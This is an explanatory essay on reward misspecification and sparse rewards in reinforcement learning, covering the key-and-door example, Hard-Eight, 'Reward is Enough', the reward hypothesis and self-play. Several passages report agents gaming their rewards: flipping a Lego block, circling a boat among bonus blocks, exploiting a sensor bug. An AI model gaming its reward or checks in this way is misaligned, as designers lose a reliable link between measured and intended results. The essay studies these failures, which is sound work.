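# Reward misspecification and the limits of learning from the task reward alone

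## Task rewards, added rewards and two ways a reward can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, called the reward. A designer writes a rule that calculates the reward from the agent's results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the reward. Researchers have used this method to beat the best human players at Go, control robots and, more recently, train language models.

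Part of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that the designer only needs to be able to score attempts at a task, not know how to do it, as Roy (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The designer's own skill therefore doesn't limit the agent's. But the scoring rule has to let the agent learn in a reasonable time and lead to behaviour the designer actually wants, and Roy observes that these two demands often conflict. Reward misspecification is a failure to meet the second demand, and it often results from trying to meet the first.

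### Agents, policies and returns

The environment is the agent's surroundings, and at any moment it is in some state. A state is a description complete enough that, together with the agent's next action, it determines the probability of whatever happens next. The agent gets an observation, picks an action, and then receives a reward and a new observation. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which gives each available action a probability. An episode is a run from a starting state to a final one, and training may take millions of episodes.

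In chess, the observation is the same as the state, but in a maze the agent sees only what is in front of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of an image of a door that could come from many places in the maze, each requiring a different action. The agent therefore needs some memory of where it has been.

What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with each reward shrunk according to how far off it lies:

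G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so a quicker route to the same reward is worth slightly more. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

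The value of a state under a given policy is the agent's expected return if it starts in that state and follows that policy. A value function gives this value for every state. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state, and most reinforcement learning is a search for such a policy.

The search is hard because the agent usually starts without a model of its environment, so it has to try an action to find out what it leads to. It must divide its steps between exploitation, which means repeating the actions that have brought the most reward so far, and exploration, which means trying others in case they bring more. Roy notes that no known method strikes the right balance in every environment. A common but crude compromise is to usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one.

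### What designers add to the task reward

The task reward, also called the extrinsic reward, is the reward specified from outside the agent for doing the task. In the standard reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Following this advice literally usually produces a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

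Such a reward tends to be sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere and random behaviour almost never reaches it. The second condition matters more. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure sparsity by how likely an agent is to find the reward if it picks every action with equal probability. By this measure, a game that gives a reward only once per episode is not sparse if a random player often finds it. A random player may rarely find a reward because it is very far from the start or available only briefly. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. For example, a navigating agent might earn a little each time it gets closer to its destination.

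An auxiliary reward is any reward that a designer adds to the task reward to help learning along. In the simplest arrangement the agent maximises

r = r_task + β · r_aux

where the weight β sets how much the addition counts. The addition may pay for progress or for reaching a subgoal. It may also be an exploration bonus, which pays for reaching states that are new, surprising or hard to predict. Some bonuses grow as a state becomes rarer in the agent's experience. Others equal the error that the agent makes when it predicts what it will see next. Sutton and Barto use a bonus themselves. In one of their textbook agents they replace the reward r with r + κ√τ, where κ is a constant and τ counts the time steps since the agent last tried the action, so that neglected actions become steadily more attractive. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, remark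 in a footnote that this breaks the textbook's own advice.

An auxiliary loss is easy to confuse with an auxiliary reward. It is an extra prediction task for the agent's neural network: guessing the depth of the scene ahead, say, or whether the episode is close to its end. Roy writes the combined training objective as

J_total(π) = J_R(π) − Σ λₖLₖ(π)

Here J_R is the expected return of the policy π, each Lₖ is the error on one prediction task, and each λₖ is a weight. The predictions and the policy share the first layers of the network, so the network can learn something useful about the environment even when every reward is zero. A badly chosen prediction task can still interfere with the main task, but unlike an auxiliary reward, it does not reward the agent for doing anything other than the main task.

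The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not any reward expresses it. The reward that the agent maximises, including any added rewards, is a proxy reward.

### Ranking correctly and teaching well

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a reward function as ranking all policies by expected return. The designer also has a ranking, and the reward is misspecified, in the strict sense, when the two differ. A reward can rank the right policy first and still misorder the others. This does no harm if the agent finds the optimal policy, but it may do considerable harm if the agent stops short of it.

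This definition does not address learning, and an agent may learn nothing from a reward that ranks every policy correctly. Catacora Ocana and colleagues explain that if every reward the agent has received is zero, it estimates the same return for every policy and cannot tell how to improve. The usual exploration rules then choose actions at random. Sparse rewards are, by definition, ones that random behaviour almost never finds, so the estimates stay the same and the agent does not improve.

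The best-known case is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must fetch a key and carry it back to a locked door to leave the first room. In 2015, DQN, a program that learned many Atari games from the screen image alone, never scored above zero on this one. General-purpose methods have since reached about 11,000 points, roughly enough to finish the first level. The reward described the game correctly, since a higher score did mean better play, but DQN never earned any points to learn from.

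In the opposite failure, the agent learns well from the reward but learns the wrong behaviour. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised that face and earned the reward without any stacking. This is called reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. The reward was higher for flipping the block than for clumsy attempts at stacking it, although the designer would have preferred the attempts. Flipping the block is a failure only if the aim is to get the blocks stacked. Krakovna and colleagues add that someone testing learning algorithms could fairly call it a success,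 because the agent found a way to maximise the reward it was given.

One can often tell the two failures apart from the training record. If the agent fails the task and its reward has stayed at zero, it has learned nothing from the reward. If it fails while its reward climbs, the reward more likely ranks behaviours wrongly. How well an agent learns from a reward depends partly on the agent. A program that already has a complete model of a small environment can compute the optimal policy without exploring, so a single distant reward is no obstacle. The learner also matters among agents that do have to explore. Booth and colleagues trained such agents on many candidate rewards for one task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one. Misspecification, by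 contrast, depends only on the reward, the environment and what the designer wants, so a better learner does not fix it and may find the loophole sooner.

The reason people run the two failures together, presumably, is that the usual remedy for the first is a common cause of the second. A designer whose agent learns nothing from a sparse reward adds payments along the way. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, the aim was to finish the race quickly and the agent earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under the combined reward was to circle round the same few blocks indefinitely, and the agent learned to do so. (One family of additions, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It pays the discounted change in a score that the designer assigns to states.)

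Booth and colleagues have evidence that experts often make mistakes like the one in the boat example, so carelessness may not explain it. They asked 30 experienced practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many as possible of 200 time steps not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again. Each participant chose an algorithm, its settings, and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy departed significantly from the task.

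This can happen even with only four numbers to choose. A designer might reward quenching thirst because it is a step towards eating. If being hungry with thirst quenched earns at least as much as either of the fed states, the best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking. Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to a difference in how people and algorithms treat the numbers. The experts tended to use each number to rate how good a situation was, whereas the algorithm adds the numbers up over time, so a modest reward received 200 times outweighs a large one received rarely. In this grid world, algorithms can often learn from the reward for not being hungry alone. Added rewards speed up learning, but many of the experts who got the task wrong did not need to add any.

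### The key and the door

A small invented example helps distinguish the two failures. In each episode, an agent makes up to twenty choices in a row, each between a correct option and a wrong one. A wrong choice ends the episode, and the agent starts again from the beginning. The agent gets a key after the tenth correct choice and opens a door after the twentieth. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives a reward, including getting the key.

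The state is the number of correct choices made so far, which the agent can observe in the plain version of the example. The correct options are the same in every episode, but the agent starts with no information about which they are. A policy consists of twenty probabilities, one for each choice.

The true objective is to open the door, and the task reward matches it exactly, so the reward is not misspecified. Every success takes twenty choices, so discounting shrinks the reward by the same factor each time, and one policy has a higher value than another if and only if it is more likely to open the door. However, the reward is very sparse. The agent receives zero reward until it makes twenty correct choices in a single episode.

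A designer could try to fix this by rewarding the agent for getting the key or for every correct choice, or by adding a bonus for reaching points in the sequence that the agent has seldom reached. The designer could also add an auxiliary loss that trains the network to predict whether the agent is about to get the key. Whether opening the door still ranks highest depends on how large the added rewards are and whether the agent can collect them more than once.

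### Difficulties an environment can combine

Sparse rewards usually occur alongside other difficulties. Catacora Ocana and colleagues collected most of those listed below from earlier studies of sparse-reward learning, though delay and misleading early rewards are not separate entries in their list. The right-hand column shows how each difficulty could arise in the key-and-door example.

| Difficulty | What it means | In the key-and-door example |
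|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Random behaviour almost never meets a reward | Only the door pays |
| Delay | The reward comes long after the actions that earned it | The first choice matters as much as the last, but the payment follows the last |
| Partial observability | The agent sees only part of the state | The agent cannot see whether it holds the key |
| Randomness | The same action in the same state can have different results | The environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous choice instead of carrying out the new one |
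| Distractors | Something changes in view but has no bearing on the task | A television along the way keeps changing its picture |
| Retracing steps | The agent must go back through places it has already visited | The door stands at the starting point, and the agent must bring the key back to it |
| Irreversible mistakes | The agent cannot undo an error, or the error ends the episode | A wrong choice ends the episode |
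| Misleading early rewards | A small reward close by leads away from a larger one | A coin lies behind one of the wrong options |
| Changing layouts | Each episode looks different but the aim is the same | Signs mark the correct options, and their order is new every time |

The plain version already has sparse and delayed rewards and irreversible mistakes. The other difficulties can be added one at a time or together, and their effects may multiply when they are combined.

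A reward can be delayed without being sparse. Two players who move at random in a simple board game will each win fairly often, so the reward is not sparse, but it arrives only at the end and doesn't show which moves deserve credit. Working that out is the credit-assignment problem, which remains even for an agent that receives rewards in every episode. People often treat delay and sparsity as one problem, and *Lecture Reward Engineering*, a set of teaching slides, puts them under a single heading, "Delayed (Sparse) Rewards".

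Some environments also make learning easier. Catacora Ocana and colleagues point to simulators that let a researcher start an episode from any state, and to worlds where the agent can always return to where it was. With both, a researcher can start the agent one step from the goal and gradually move the starting point back. In the key-and-door example, the agent would begin at the twentieth choice, where a random guess opens the door half the time.

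## Why combined difficulties defeat learning from the task reward alone

Few tasks let a researcher start the agent next to the goal. An agent that starts at the first choice of the key-and-door example has no direction in which to improve, and keeps choosing at random, until it happens to open the door. (Language-model training stalls in the same way when every attempt at a problem fails.)

### Counting the episodes

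A random agent gets each choice right half the time, so it opens the door in one episode out of 2²⁰. On average it needs 1,048,576 episodes for its first success.

Now suppose the agent also gets a correct signal when it picks up the key. Choosing at random, it reaches the key about once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, episodes. Once it has learned the first ten choices, it can repeat them and find the other ten in about 1,024 more episodes. Ignoring the time needed to learn from each signal, the total is about 2,048 episodes, 512 times fewer than before. The agent no longer has to get both halves right by chance in the same episode, so the two search times add instead of multiplying. With thirty choices, the agent would need about a billion episodes without signals and about 3,000 with a signal after every tenth choice.

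The figure of a million depends on the agent as well as the task. In the plain version of the example, an agent that remembered which option ended the episode at each point, and avoided it afterwards, would fail at most twenty times and open the door by its twenty-first episode. The reward would be zero in every failed episode, so the agent would have to learn from what its choices did. An agent that learns from the task reward alone does not use that information.

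### Writing the same goal as a cost

A small change to the reward can make an agent use some of this information. Two obvious ways to reward an agent for reaching a goal are to give a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, or to give −1 for every action until the agent gets there. If the agent can always reach the goal eventually, both make the shortest route the best one, though the first needs a discount factor below 1.

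A reward at the goal and a penalty for each action have very different effects on Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, then replaces that estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. Suppose every estimate starts at zero. With a reward only at the goal, every update before the first success leaves the estimate at zero, so the agent wanders at random. With a penalty of −1 per action, the first try of an action lowers its estimate to −1 or less. Untried actions still have estimates of zero, so the agent tries those next. The lowered estimates therefore record where the agent has been, though they contain no information about where the goal is.

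Earlier researchers had concluded that search of this kind often takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that changing the reward or the starting estimates is enough to avoid this. Action penalties and high starting estimates both work by making untried actions look better than tried ones. *Exploration with and without a Map*, also by Koenig and Simmons, reports that with action penalties and zero starting estimates, Q-learning reaches the goal in at most on the order of n³ steps, where n is the number of states. No algorithm that must learn what its actions do by trying them has a better worst case across all environments. An algorithm that also builds a map does better in some of them, and in one example it needs on the order of n² steps where Q-learning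 can need n³.

The key-and-door example has 21 states, so the bound is 21³, or 9,261, up to a constant factor. A random agent makes about two choices per episode, so its million episodes come to about two million choices. The missing constant makes these numbers only roughly comparable, but adding a choice to the task doubles the random agent's total and barely changes the bound.

The result holds only if the number of states is finite, each action always has the same effect, the agent sees the full state, the environment does not change, and every state can be reached from every other. The plain key-and-door example breaks the last condition, because a wrong choice ends the episode. A penalty for each choice would then change the task. Failing at once would give a total penalty of 1 and opening the door a total of 20, so the best policy would be to fail at once. The penalty works as intended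 if a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start and the episode continues until the door opens.

Traps cause a similar problem. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies robots for which reaching the goal matters more than speed and a staircase or steep slope could end the journey. The choice between rewarding the goal and penalizing actions interacts with the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, for example, a penalty of 1 per step for being stuck forever adds up to only 10 after discounting. A safe route of twenty steps has a total penalty of 8.8. A two-step route with an even chance of getting stuck has an expected penalty of about 6, so an agent minimizing the expected penalty should take the risk, which is presumably not what the owner wants.

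A bound of n³ also allows a very long search when n is large. If a television along the way cycles through a hundred pictures, and the agent treats every combination of position and picture as a separate state, n grows a hundredfold and n³ a millionfold. An agent that sees through a camera has far more states than that. Koenig and Simmons's *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* relates the difficulty of the search to the properties of the state space, and shows that prior knowledge of its layout reduces this difficulty further.

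### What delay, hidden state, noise and new layouts add

Delay slows learning even after the first success. When basic Q-learning first opens the door, it raises only the estimate for the twentieth choice. To raise the estimate for the nineteenth, the agent has to make nineteen correct choices again, mostly by luck, and so on back to the first. The expected total is 2²⁰ + 2¹⁹ + … + 2, or about 2.1 million episodes, twice the time to the first success. Agents that store past episodes and learn from them repeatedly avoid much of this, but they still face the credit-assignment problem in tasks where, unlike here, some of the steps before a success did not contribute to it.

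Hidden state can limit what the agent achieves, however long it trains. Suppose the ten choices after the key take place in the same ten rooms as the ten before it, and the agent cannot see whether it holds the key. In five of the rooms, the correct option on the way back differs from the one on the way out. An agent without memory can do no better in those rooms than toss a coin, which gets both visits right a quarter of the time. Even with perfect choices elsewhere, it opens the door on average once in 1,024 (4⁵) episodes. An agent with memory can open it every time once it has learned what to remember.

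Noise makes both success and failure less informative. Suppose the correct sequence switches between the left and right options ten times, and the environment repeats the agent's previous choice a quarter of the time, the rate Catacora Ocana and colleagues used in an experiment. A perfect policy gets through each switch three times out of four, so it opens the door in only about 6% of episodes. A random agent now needs about 2.5 million episodes for its first success, because repetition makes switches rarer.

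New layouts reduce what the agent can learn from a success. If signs mark the correct options and their order changes every episode, the twenty choices that opened the door last time have a one in 1,048,576 chance of opening it next time. The rule of following the signs still works, but many other patterns fit a single success equally well. If the agent needed a hundred successes to identify the rule, it would take about 105 million episodes of random choices to get them.

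Some of these effects multiply. If noise makes successes 2.4 times rarer, and new layouts mean the agent needs a hundred successes, the search takes 240 times as long. Difficulties can also interact, when one removes the agent's way of getting around another. In the plain version, the agent can get around sparse rewards by keeping a list of the options that ended an episode. With noise, a correct choice sometimes ends the episode too, so the agent crosses off options it needs. With new layouts, the list is out of date by the next episode. If the agent cannot see how many correct choices it has made, it does not know which entry on the list applies. It could in principle learn to keep count and to read the signs, but only from successes, and it almost never succeeds without those skills.

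### Rewards that lead away from the goal

An early reward can be worse than none. If a coin worth 0.1 is behind the wrong option at the first choice, the agent finds it within an episode or two, and its previously flat estimates then favour that option. An agent that takes the best-looking option nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random will then get past the first choice only one time in twenty. The expected number of episodes needed to find the door rises from about 1 million to 10.5 million.

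In the 2011 paper *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a misleading score in a maze. They bred neural networks to steer a simulated robot by keeping and varying the networks that scored best, a form of evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In one version, a network scored higher the closer its robot ended up to the goal. The harder of their mazes had dead ends near the goal, and the real route first led away from it, so the best-scoring robots were stuck behind a wall. This version solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. A second version ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far its final position was from the positions other robots had reached. It solved the same maze in 39 of 40 runs.

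The distance score was dense and correctly ranked reaching the goal as the best outcome, but it failed because the agents had to pass through worse scores to get there. Searching for novelty worked partly because the researchers measured novelty by comparing final positions. A closed maze has a limited range of final positions, so a search for new ones will probably find the goal. In an environment where the agent can do endless new things unrelated to the task, the same search could continue indefinitely without reaching the goal.

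Agents in simulated control tasks still fall into similar traps. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, took fifteen such tasks and added a penalty for large actions to the task reward. An agent can avoid this penalty by hardly moving. When two widely used algorithms, TD3 and SAC, were trained on the full reward from the start, they never learned some of the tasks, including running and spinning an object with a finger, and got most of their score there from keeping their actions small. Training on the task reward first and adding the penalty later led to the same final reward function, but the results were as good or better in almost every case. The order mattered because an agent that can already run would lose reward by standing still. Delaying the penalty made no difference in tasks that the agent could not learn from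 the task reward alone.

### Mild difficulties in combination

The maze and the penalty each involve one main difficulty. Engineers applying reinforcement learning to real machines usually face several at once. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) listed nine difficulties, including delays, partial observability and limited data. They noted that there had been little research on algorithms that deal with all nine together.

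In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured what happens when several difficulties occur at once. The four simulated control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid. They trained D4PG and DMPO, two of the strongest algorithms of the time, for 30,000 episodes on each task. These tasks have dense rewards, which the agent earns at each step for things like staying upright and moving at the right speed, so sparse rewards cannot explain a failure.

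The researchers first tested the difficulties one at a time. Both algorithms coped well with late rewards, and on most tasks performance didn't drop much until rewards arrived about 100 steps late. Late observations, late actions, and sensors that stuck or dropped out did more damage. Adding meaningless variables to the observations did little more than slow learning slightly.

They then combined mild versions of these difficulties. At the easy level, observations and actions each arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. They also added a little noise to both observations and actions, gave each sensor a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, put ten meaningless variables in the observation, and varied a physical property, such as the length of the pole, from episode to episode. They had chosen settings at which the algorithms still performed close to their best when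 facing only one difficulty. The medium and hard levels used larger values. D4PG's average scores, out of a possible 1,000, were as follows.

| Task | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

DMPO did worse on the humanoid, falling from 788 to 1.3 at the easy level.

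A rough calculation helps show whether the difficulties interacted or their separate effects simply multiplied. The easy level combines nine difficulties. If each one independently left D4PG with the same share of its score, that share would have to be between 93% and 97% to produce the easy results on the first three tasks, which fits the description of the settings as mild individually. For the humanoid it would have to be 78%, which is hard to call close to the best performance, so something beyond multiplication probably happened there. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe, when discussing another difficulty, that the humanoid is the least stable of the four bodies and the four-legged one the most stable. An unstable body may tolerate a late observation or a noisy action but fall when it gets both, after which it earns almost no reward.

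The scores are limited evidence about learning because late actions and broken sensors make the humanoid harder to control even for a perfect controller, and nobody knows what such a controller would score at the easy level. The researchers also describe their agents as naive because neither was designed for these difficulties. An agent with a memory of its recent observations and actions might do considerably better.

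### Hard-Eight

In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) combined sparse rewards with hidden state and changing layouts in a set of eight tasks called Hard-Eight. The agent sees a three-dimensional world in first person, through a small image, and can choose from 46 actions. In every task, it must collect a large apple, which ends the episode. In all but one of the tasks, it gets no positive reward before that. Colours, positions and sometimes shapes change between episodes.

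In the Baseball task, the agent has to find a stick, pick it up, knock a ball off a tall stand, pick up the ball, touch it to a sensor to open a door, and walk through to the apple. In Remember Sensor, it sees a coloured sensor, walks down a long hallway to a room full of blocks, and has to bring back the block of the same colour. In Push Blocks, pushing the wrong block into a hole makes the episode impossible to finish.

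The researchers tried three established methods, each of which had some of the equipment the tasks call for:

- R2D2 has memory but learns only from its own experience. It held the best results on a standard set of 57 Atari games.
- DQfD learns from human demonstrations as well as its own experience, but has no memory. It had done well on *Montezuma's Revenge*.
- Behaviour cloning has memory and learns to copy the demonstrations, but never practises in the environment.

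None of them learned any of the eight tasks. R2D2 and DQfD trained for at least 10 billion steps on each, and R2D2 never got a positive reward. The other two methods occasionally got one on two of the tasks, but too rarely to show on the graphs.

Gulcehre and colleagues also tried adding an exploration method based on randomised value estimates to R2D2, which still earned nothing. They then trained a different agent, IMPALA, with pixel control, which rewards changes in the image. They call this an auxiliary reward, although in its original form pixel control trains extra outputs of the network and leaves the agent's own reward alone, which makes it closer to an auxiliary loss. It failed on every task they tried it on. (An agent with a curiosity bonus later learned most of the eight without demonstrations.)

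The team's agent, R2D3, has memory and trains on a mix of human demonstrations and its own attempts. Three people recorded a total of 100 demonstrations for each task. The best mix contained surprisingly little demonstration data, which on most tasks was one extract in every 256. R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and did at least as well as the human demonstrators on four.

The demonstrations seem to have helped mainly by steering the agent's exploration. In Push Blocks, R2D3 did not begin to improve from rewards until after about 20 billion steps, but after 5 billion it was already spending its time in the relevant part of the room and moving the blocks far more than R2D2, which wandered randomly. In Baseball, R2D3 soon learned to pick up and raise the stick, while R2D2 rarely touched it, and touched it even less as training went on.

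The three methods that failed each lacked a different component (memory, demonstrations or practice), while R2D3 had all three. This fits the idea that difficulties interact, since a method that copes with one can still fail because of another. However, the evidence is indirect, because the researchers removed parts of the agent but did not simplify the tasks. The results therefore do not show whether R2D2 would have succeeded with fixed layouts, or with everything in view.

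R2D3 failed on two tasks, Remember Sensor and Throw Across. In Throw Across, the agent has to throw one object over a gap and carry another around the gap. The researchers first suspected that memory was the problem, since these two tasks require the most of it. On Throw Across, the demonstrations may have been a bigger problem, since only 54% of them had succeeded. After the researchers added 30 more demonstrations, the agent solved the task in every run. On Remember Sensor, shortening the episodes and improving the agent's memory led to only occasional successes.

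Of the six tasks R2D3 learned, it solved one, Wall Sensor Stack, by exploiting a bug in the environment. The agent is supposed to stack two blocks so that one rests against a sensor and keeps a door open, as all the demonstrators did. R2D3 instead found that pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way kept the sensor active after the block was gone. Only one of its five runs made any progress on this task. After fixing the bug, the team confirmed that the agent could learn to stack the blocks. The agent's only reward was for the apple, so a sparse task reward with nothing added to it did not prevent the agent from exploiting a loophole.

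## The view that the task reward is enough

Failures like those on Hard-Eight lead many designers to add something to the reward. Some of the field's leading researchers think this is a mistake, or at best a stopgap. In their view, designers should reward an agent only for what they want it to achieve, and rely on better learning algorithms and richer environments to overcome such failures.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, makes the best-known case for this view. It proposes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". For example, a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about them. It needs no separate reward for perception, planning, memory or social skill, because it would go hungry without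 them.

A designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by giving an agent +1 each time it identifies an object correctly. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that abilities appear without being rewarded directly, and under many different rewards. Even an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

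The main evidence for this view comes from the game of Go. Researchers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. DeepMind's AlphaZero program received a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all these parts of the game together and discovered new opening sequences.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

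Silver and colleagues make no claim about how much experience an agent needs, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. The failures in Hard-Eight therefore don't refute their hypothesis. This also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since its defenders can blame any failure on the learner.

"Reward is Enough" defines a reward as a measure of progress towards a goal, which the agent may receive at every step. A squirrel's changing hunger, for example, can provide feedback throughout the day. The paper says that learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without such intermediate feedback, so it does not claim that a sparse reward is enough.

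Silver and colleagues also let the agent learn from things other than the reward. It can predict what it will observe and use the predictions to plan, or it can watch other agents. Auxiliary losses are compatible with the view that the task reward is enough. Silver and colleagues also point to value estimates, which give the agent feedback before the reward arrives, but these help little until the agent has found some reward to predict.

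### Rewards that come from the world

By 2025 most work on AI had moved to language models, which learned largely from human writing and human ratings. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this limits what a model can achieve. A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model cannot discover a good strategy that raters underrate. They recommend grounded rewards, which measure what happens after someone acts on the answer. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe.

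They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

Most users' goals are less precise than proving a theorem. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines signals from the environment into a single reward based on the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then be corrected over time according to how satisfied the user is.

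This is very different from a win or a loss at Go. The agent would maximise a learned proxy made of several signals, and someone can raise a signal such as a step count by shaking the phone. Silver and Sutton compare the corrections to the way people revise the goals they set each other when someone games those goals, and concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### When a reward can express a goal

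The view also assumes that a reward can express what the designer wants. Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. It concerns what rewards can express, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent gains by pursuing one.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when Sutton's claim is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences also cover lotteries, which give each of several histories some probability. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

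- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, at the same odds, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

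The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. They guarantee that a number u can represent the value of each history. A designer could then reward each step by the change in u, but calculating this might require a memory of everything that had happened. With the fifth condition, the value of a history h with a step t put in front of it is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

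so the reward r(t) depends on that step alone.

Some simple goals break the fifth condition. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, and the designer wants it to turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. The better turn in the second room is then the opposite of the turn taken in the first. Under the fifth condition, putting a step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them but never reverse it, so no reward based only on the latest turn can express this goal. The problem disappears if the observation in the second room includes the first turn.

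The theorem does not establish whether an agent could learn from the reward, and it implies that some goals require a sparse one. In the key-and-door example, suppose the designer cares only about whether the door opens, and is indifferent between taking a step that doesn't open it and doing nothing. A history consisting of only that step is then worth zero, so the step's reward must be zero too. The reward that fits a given set of preferences is unique apart from its scale, so the designer cannot replace it with a denser one without changing the preferences it expresses.

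### Why winning was enough in Go

AlphaZero's reward was delayed but not sparse. The program played against itself, and a player facing an equal opponent wins about half its games. The result of an even contest carries one bit of information, compared with about 0.00002 bits for a random episode in the key-and-door example.

How often a player is rewarded depends on the opponent as much as on the game. A beginner who played only against top professionals would lose almost every time, under the same rules and with the same reward. In self-play, the opponent starts equally ignorant and improves at the same rate, so wins stay frequent. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a curriculum from easy to hard, and credits it with cutting training time from weeks or months for AlphaGo, which also learned from human games, to days for its successor, AlphaGo Zero.

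The method is older than either program. TD-Gammon (Tesauro, 1995) learned backgammon by playing itself and learning from the outcome, and it surpassed all earlier backgammon programs. Self-play also works when players cannot see each other's cards. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), an agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of its games against a fixed strategy called Smart, while one trained against earlier versions of itself won 40.6%. Training only against Smart also gave worse results than training against the current self, even when Smart was the test opponent.

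AlphaGo Zero had help besides frequent wins. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* points out that it also had the rules of the game, which it could use to look ahead. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that self-play agents may cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat their earlier selves, and that training against a mixture of all past versions prevents this. But the mixture may need a schedule. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), on a rummy-style card game, training against a pool of past selves without a schedule broke down after about ten million steps. The final recipe moved gradually from random opponents to self-play and included a small bonus related to unmatched cards, so the researchers used an auxiliary reward even in a competitive game.

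### Tasks without an equal opponent

Puzzles, mazes and most single-robot tasks have no opponent to keep success frequent. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018) contrast the cube with Go, where every game ends in a reward. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ configurations, only one of which is solved, and an agent turning the faces at random might never reach it. They gave a reward of 1 for the solved cube and −1 for every other configuration. The cubic bound for Q-learning with action penalties is too large to help here, since 4.3 × 10¹⁹ cubed is about 8 × 10⁵⁸.

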